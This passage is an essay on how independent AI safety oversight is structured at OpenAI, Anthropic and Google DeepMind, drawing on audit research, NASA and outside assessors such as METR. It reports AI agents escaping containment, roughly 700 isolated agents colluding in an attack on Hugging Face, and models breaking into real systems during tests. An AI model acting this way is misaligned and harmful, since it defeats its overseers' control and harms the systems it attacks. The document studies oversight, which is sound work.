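| August 2026 (reported) | Divided Preparedness work by subject | It had not disbanded the team |

Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment didn't mainly review launches, so counting them as three lost safety checks would be misleading. Superalignment was a research team, and its remaining members joined other research teams, Fortune (2024) reported. AGI Readiness mostly gave advice. Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that when OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, it moved the members to other divisions and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam resigned that July, days before the news about Heidecke,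 Gizmodo reported.

Preparedness is the most important case because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that neither side disputes that the work was divided. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI.

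Dividing the work puts each expert closer to the engineers who can fix a problem, but it also makes dangers that involve several subjects easier to miss. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills that can also work alone for long periods might get past the safeguards the company uses to track every other risk. Somebody has to combine the separate assessments, perhaps Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, but the group has also changed. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

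In OpenAI's favor, a safety process inside research could evidently still delay a model. In early August, after the merger and the reported split, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what OpenAI calls a critical threshold. The company hasn't said who made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff persuaded the research leaders or the leaders already agreed.

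The frequent changes may have done more harm than any one structure. Preparedness had three publicly known heads between late 2023 and July 2026, and none of them kept the job for a full year. A new head needs months to learn which results to distrust and which managers tend to delay requests. If the job usually ends within a year, the head also has to think about their next job, which the company's leaders will probably decide.

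### Reviewers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic comes closest to having a permanent red team for its own safety claims. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's alignment methods and evaluations could fail. Anthropic published the team's review of the company's 2025 sabotage risk report, including the team's doubts. Leaders would find it hard to quietly drop published criticism.

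Anthropic also has an unusual body above its managers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the company justifies a launch partly by arguing that a model adds little danger to what competitors have already released.

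The trust's powers don't make the internal reviewers independent, though. The reviewers are Anthropic employees, and the company hasn't published who can remove the head of their team, who sets their pay or whether they can delay a launch. Giving the trust a vote on removing the head of the team would be a small step.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior people. In April 2025 it described an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. That council recommends safety measures and works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, then co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a head of responsibility. Under the company's safety framework, such bodies review its plans for models that reach a warning threshold.

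Unlike a junior red team, a council like this has members with the authority to change a plan on the spot. But its members also help run the company, so it is better suited to weighing objections than to finding them. Google DeepMind hasn't published the councils' votes or any minority opinions.

### When auditors want to become managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where promising staff spend a few years before moving into management. Their next boss may be someone they are auditing now. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues studied this practice in 2011, using company data and an experiment with external auditors, who decide how much to rely on a company's internal auditors. External auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground. They considered those companies' internal auditors less objective, though no less competent.

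That study measured outsiders' opinions of the auditors. A 2015 study by Christ, Masli and colleagues examined companies' accounts and found lower-quality financial reporting at those that rotated staff through internal audit. Some controls, such as an effective audit committee, seemed to offset the problem. Companies that rotate staff may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that ambition made the auditors lenient. But the same concern would apply to a red team whose members hope to run a research team next.

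Reporting to the board can also discourage frankness. In 2010 Norman, Rose and Rose gave 172 experienced internal auditors a case to assess, and varied whether they would report to management or to the board's audit committee. The auditors saw more personal danger in reporting high risks to the committee than to management, and they gave the committee lower assessments of the fraud risk.

Managers control most of an auditor's working life, and they resent being surprised in front of the board more than hearing bad news in private. If a lab gives its red team a direct line to the board but leaves pay and promotion with the managers, the team may send the board milder reports than it would have sent the managers. The lab should give the team the direct line and take pay and promotion decisions away from the managers at the same time.

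### Assigned critics and genuine ones

A lab could assign somebody to argue the other side at each launch meeting so that it doesn't have to rely on brave individuals, but this may work less well than sincere dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared discussion groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with groups in which one person played devil's advocate. It tested several versions of the role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate really held the opinion. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than any of the advocates, even when both made the same arguments.

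Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who listened to a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position. They may have felt they had considered the other side when they had only practised arguing against it.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) ran a larger experiment with people more like those in a launch meeting. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. In some groups all three had initially preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups also used a formal devil's advocacy procedure. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than the procedure did.

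Assigned critics can still help. Charles Schwenk combined earlier experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. It seems reasonable to assign a critic when nobody disagrees, but when somebody does, the lab should give that person the time to speak. Red teams fall between assigned critics and sincere dissenters, because their members have an assigned role but can find real faults. A recorded test run in which the model escapes its restrictions is evidence of a fault whether or not the tester is sincere.

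After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a permanent devil's advocate, a small unit that challenges the agency's analysts' assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the agency's research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's officers were experienced and had a good reputation among the analysts. On paper, few internal red teams have a better reporting line, since the unit's memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and to all the major decision-makers.

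In the weeks before 7 October 2023, according to Israeli press reports, the unit's head circulated papers that questioned the accepted view that Hamas was deterred and didn't want a major conflict. The papers don't appear to have predicted the date or form of the attack, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people. The decision-makers had access to the warnings but kept their view.

Part of the difficulty may be that when a unit has to argue against every important assessment, readers can't infer much from its disagreement with any one of them. They will also remember earlier papers whose warnings didn't come true. But sincere dissent can be dismissed too. The New York Times reported that an intelligence analyst had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. A colonel praised her analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

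An independent team can make sure its warning reaches the decision-maker, but that doesn't mean the warning will be believed. A lab can at least require the decision-maker to answer the team's main evidence in writing and name a result that would change the decision. If the colonel had been required to say what kind of exercise would count as preparation for a real attack, the analyst might have been able to point to one.

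### NASA's separate authority

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the shuttle programme controlled much of the money for the engineers and safety staff who were supposed to check it. The programme could also waive its own technical requirements. It had 3,233 waivers for the shuttle's most critical parts, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

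The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or costs. NASA set one up, then changed it in 2006 into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. The people in these posts work alongside the projects, but the projects don't pay for them.

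Before the shuttle Discovery's flight that July, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam could still break off from parts of the fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their positions on record but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that is only weak evidence about who was right.

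The way NASA disagreed with the two men matters here. The person in charge knew who objected and why, took responsibility for the decision, and left both men in their jobs. NASA's arrangement also shows that the argument about OpenAI is partly a false choice, because safety staff can sit with the engineers every day while someone else pays them and decides their promotions.

But even an authority like this can lose influence. In 2005, a team at MIT under Nancy Leveson simulated NASA's original design. In some runs the authority remained effective. In others its influence faded and risk rose, partly because after a few years without an accident, the authority looked like an expense the agency could cut.

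### Why a leader may want sceptics to carry out the decision

A leader can also benefit from disagreement without giving anyone a veto. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar model an organization in which a boss chooses a project and a subordinate carries it out. The subordinate works harder on a project she likes and on one she believes is right. If she shares the boss's tastes, the boss can ignore the evidence and still get her full effort, so a subordinate with different tastes gives the boss more reason to follow the evidence.

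In a simplified example of this mechanism, a leader must either release a model now or delay it for a fix. The two options start out equally likely to be right, and the leader has private evidence that is correct 80% of the time. A plan succeeds if it is right and the engineers execute it well. The chance that they execute it well equals their confidence that it is right, or half that if they dislike the plan. The leader values a successful release four times as much as a successful delay.

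Suppose the evidence points to a delay, but the engineers love releases. If the leader always releases, the engineers are 50% confident in a release, so releasing is worth 4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the leader. The engineers would be 80% confident in a delay but dislike it, so delaying is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. So the leader releases despite the evidence, and because this happens every time, plans succeed 25% of the time.

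If the engineers prefer delays, releasing against the evidence is worth at most 4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the leader, while delaying is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. So the leader follows the evidence, the engineers know it, and plans succeed 48% of the time. A decision to release is also more convincing to the engineers, because they know this leader releases only when the evidence supports it.

Scepticism can make a release less likely to succeed, because engineers put less effort into a release they dislike. If releasing were right 95% of the time, the leader would release with either team, but plans would succeed about 90% of the time with the enthusiasts and 45% with the sceptics. Landier and colleagues conclude that dissent is most valuable when the right choice is uncertain and information can improve the decision. Those conditions seem to fit the launch of a powerful new model better than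 a routine update.

This supports having sceptics inside research rather than on a separate committee that only comments on the plan, because the benefit comes from the people who do the work. But it works only if the leader can't easily replace the sceptics with enthusiasts. In later work with Julien Sauvagnat, the three economists measured how many of a company's top executives had joined before its chief executive took over, on the theory that such people are more independent. Companies with fewer of them were less profitable and had lower shareholder returns after large acquisitions. This is only suggestive, since long-serving executives may also leave because their company is already doing badly.

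### What independence costs

A separate team can become isolated. Colleagues who expect it to report their mistakes may stop inviting it to meetings or sharing half-formed worries with it. Its members may also no longer know how the lab builds models. In the industrial control systems case, the manager knew about a safeguard that the researcher's tests had left out. Without that kind of knowledge, a red team could spend all five weeks attacking a version of the model that nobody intended to release.

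A rule that entitles the red team to documents doesn't fully keep it up to date, because much of what it needs to know isn't written down. One member could attend the developers' planning meetings and ask before each round of tests which safeguards will change. If developers reject a growing share of the team's findings because those findings concern an old version, that is a warning sign that the team lacks current information.

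A red team can also make everyone else feel less responsible. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Colleagues with defined jobs differ from strangers in an emergency, but engineers may similarly assume that the red team will catch whatever they miss.

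Suppose developers find 60% of a model's serious faults themselves and the red team finds half of the rest. Then 20% of the faults remain, compared with 40% if there were no red team. If the developers relax and find only 20% themselves, the red team receives twice as many faults, finds half of them, and leaves 40%, so the lab is no safer than it would be if it had no red team and the developers still found 60%.

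To keep developers from leaving safety to the red team, the lab can make them sign their own risk assessment before the red team sees the model. It should then count how many of the red team's findings the developers' routine tests ought to have caught. A count that keeps rising would suggest that the developers have begun to rely on the red team.

Bringing researchers into the red team for a couple of years would keep its knowledge current, but it would also recreate the problem of auditors who want to become managers. The board could limit this by setting their pay during that time and guaranteeing them a later job under a manager whose work they haven't reviewed. The head and a few others should stay longer, so that somebody on the team remembers which warnings the lab dismissed two years ago.

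## How to keep outside assessors independent

Nobody at the lab writes an outside assessor's performance review or decides whether she gets promoted. The lab's staff can also take their findings to her. If a manager rejects a researcher's estimate of 6%, the researcher could explain it to an assessor who understands the test logs and didn't sign the risk report.

Preparing material for an outside assessor can reveal problems that a company's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while staff were putting together transcripts for METR, they came across a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Nobody seems to have hidden it. Anthropic then scanned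 about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### What an assessor can lose

Assessors have career concerns too. They need access to a lab's models, and the lab usually decides whether they get it. Suppose a lab invites an assessor back 90% of the time after a mild report and 70% of the time after a harsh one, and never returns to an assessor it has dropped. An assessor that always writes mild reports can expect nine more invitations, while one that always writes harsh reports can expect 2.3. An assessor might also soften a report for an unselfish reason, which is that its replacement could be less competent or less honest.

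METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, discusses METR's need for good relationships with AI companies in a footnote. METR says its investigators knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. The footnote is a reason to trust METR more, but readers still can't tell which sentences this concern changed.

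Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, lost his access altogether. He was one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 in 2022, before OpenAI released it. According to the account he gave publicly in November 2023, he found the model remarkably capable and the safety testing thin, so he asked some friends who knew the field for advice and then spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. He said the board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. The board member later told him they had heard he had been indiscreet, and OpenAI removed him from the testing programme.

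Labenz had discussed a secret model with people outside the programme, so OpenAI may have had a reason other than his criticism to remove him. He also came to think that the company had released GPT-4 more responsibly than he had feared. But an assessor who reads his account will notice that he lost his access after going to the people who were supposed to supervise the company.

Money can influence assessors as well. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all of its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Some decline, and those who accept still know who will decide on their next contract. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, takes the opposite view from METR and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators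 should be paid for their work, as they are in older industries. Relying on donations also carries a risk, because donors who worry about AI may prefer to fund alarming findings.

Assessors' past and future jobs can also affect their independence. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, had joined METR by November, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Mikita Balesni moved from Apollo to OpenAI. People who have worked at a lab know where to look for problems, but they may be too lenient with old friends or too hard on an old employer. An assessor who hopes to work at a lab has the same reason to be tactful as an internal auditor who wants to become a manager. OpenAI now has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods" for the assessors it hosts.

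### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on how to get honest reports from outside assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan present it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. For two years, the economists worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random:

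- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to some of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings were just under the limit.

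Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

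The economists introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. AI assessors also start from a better position. There is no evidence that any of them has invented a result, and METR already refuses payment from the companies it assesses.

### What would transfer to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Labs could contribute in proportion to their revenue, and the pool could pay assessors a fixed fee regardless of their findings. The pool should also pay for assessors' computing time. METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation but used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

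Random assignment is harder, because few organisations can examine a frontier model properly and they have different skills. If three are qualified to answer a question and one has a conflict of interest, a lottery between the other two achieves little. But the main purpose of random assignment in Gujarat was to stop the plant from choosing its auditor, and a public body could stop a lab from choosing its assessor by making the choice itself. The lab would still have to vet the assessor's staff for security. Somebody else should review any rejection, or the lab could use vetting to keep out its critics.

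A second team can repeat a test if it gets the same version of the model with the same safeguards. But it can't measure the risk of catastrophe the way an engineer measures smoke from a chimney, so a fund couldn't pay assessors for estimating that risk correctly. The fund could pay for thoroughness instead. It might hide 20 known examples of misbehaviour among 1,000 transcripts, then count how many the assessor finds and how many harmless transcripts the assessor wrongly flags.

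Plants in Gujarat had a reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator read the reports and could order a plant to close. A lab that receives an honest but unfavourable report may face only embarrassment.

### How METR works

METR's funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't accept money from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct, but it does use a lot of free computing from the companies. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so no lab could easily leave it short of money.

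A lab could still refuse an outside assessor access, but working with several companies at once gives the assessor some protection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so a company that dropped out of the next one would be conspicuous.

**The Hugging Face investigation.** After the July attack, OpenAI let in two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had assembled the data and again after they pointed out gaps in it. In total, they spent six days on site. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to review it, which they described as often unreliable. METR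 concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI also limited the assessors' investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its own investigation and planned fixes. The report therefore covers what the agents did, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had warned of it beforehand. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with over 100 in the private one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

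METR had asked in general terms for more access that summer. A thorough investigation would let outsiders run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse. They gave little of the credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

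If METR had said only that it agreed, without giving its reasons, readers might have assumed that the safeguards worked. Those reasons matter even more for the next launch, because the risk could rise as soon as the models improve.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. To its credit, it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. But readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes, so the publication of one harsh review doesn't show that every harsh review would be published.

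Anthropic's later terms were better. The company shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the removals mattered. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff also began working in Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

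### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to host outside evaluators, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. By then it had dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact.

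| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December |
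| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

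Some of the terms are improvements. OpenAI's contracts in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before they published anything. Now it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about unreleased models, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

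Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work for OpenAI may be valuable, but a company that a lab has considered buying, and whose main readers are the lab's own researchers, is closer to a contractor than an independent assessor.

The pilot offers little to an employee who disagrees with her manager. OpenAI approves in advance which staff may talk to Apollo. NPR reports that if anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they discuss anything substantive. If the researcher in the industrial control systems case isn't on the list and writes to Apollo about her 6% estimate, her employer finds out, and California's whistleblower law doesn't protect a disclosure to an assessor. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but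 a request that names her also draws attention to her.

A lab could fix this by letting the assessors interview everyone who contributed to a risk report and ask them all the same questions. Being interviewed would then not reveal whether someone had objected. The assessors could report how many contributors thought the rating was too low without naming them.

The pilot is also short, at six weeks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Whether OpenAI grants the access Transluce asks for in December will be a better test of Altman's promise than anything in the announcement.

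### What a state can demand

All of these assessors depend on companies choosing to give them access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had never meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight. A commenter on the LessWrong version of its Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to accept the kind of access that US crash investigators have, or the law to require it after serious incidents.

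California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its pilot, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

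The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state says OpenAI did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The admission about the 80 incidents should be fairly easy to confirm, since the state presumably has it in writing, but a "culture" is much harder to prove. ABC News' first report included no response from OpenAI. According to NPR, Altman said at a conference that day that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", which doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld information from the state.

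If the complaint is accurate, METR's guests got far more detail about one incident in six days than the Attorney General got with subpoenas. OpenAI had less to fear from METR, which could embarrass it but couldn't sue. The state, however, could ask about things OpenAI had excluded from METR's review, including the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, whereas an assessor that gets no answer can only report that.

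Lawsuits could make internal dissent harder. The complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. A company that sees its employees' words used against it in court may advise its other employees to put fewer doubts in writing. A researcher who follows that advice loses the dated record that would protect her.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, offers a partial answer to this problem. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, but it doesn't punish anyone, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An AI equivalent could choose the assessors, pay them from a central fund and give them the right to interview any employee in private. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate a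 model. But the Commission can also fine those companies, so they may answer its questions as cautiously as OpenAI allegedly answered California's.
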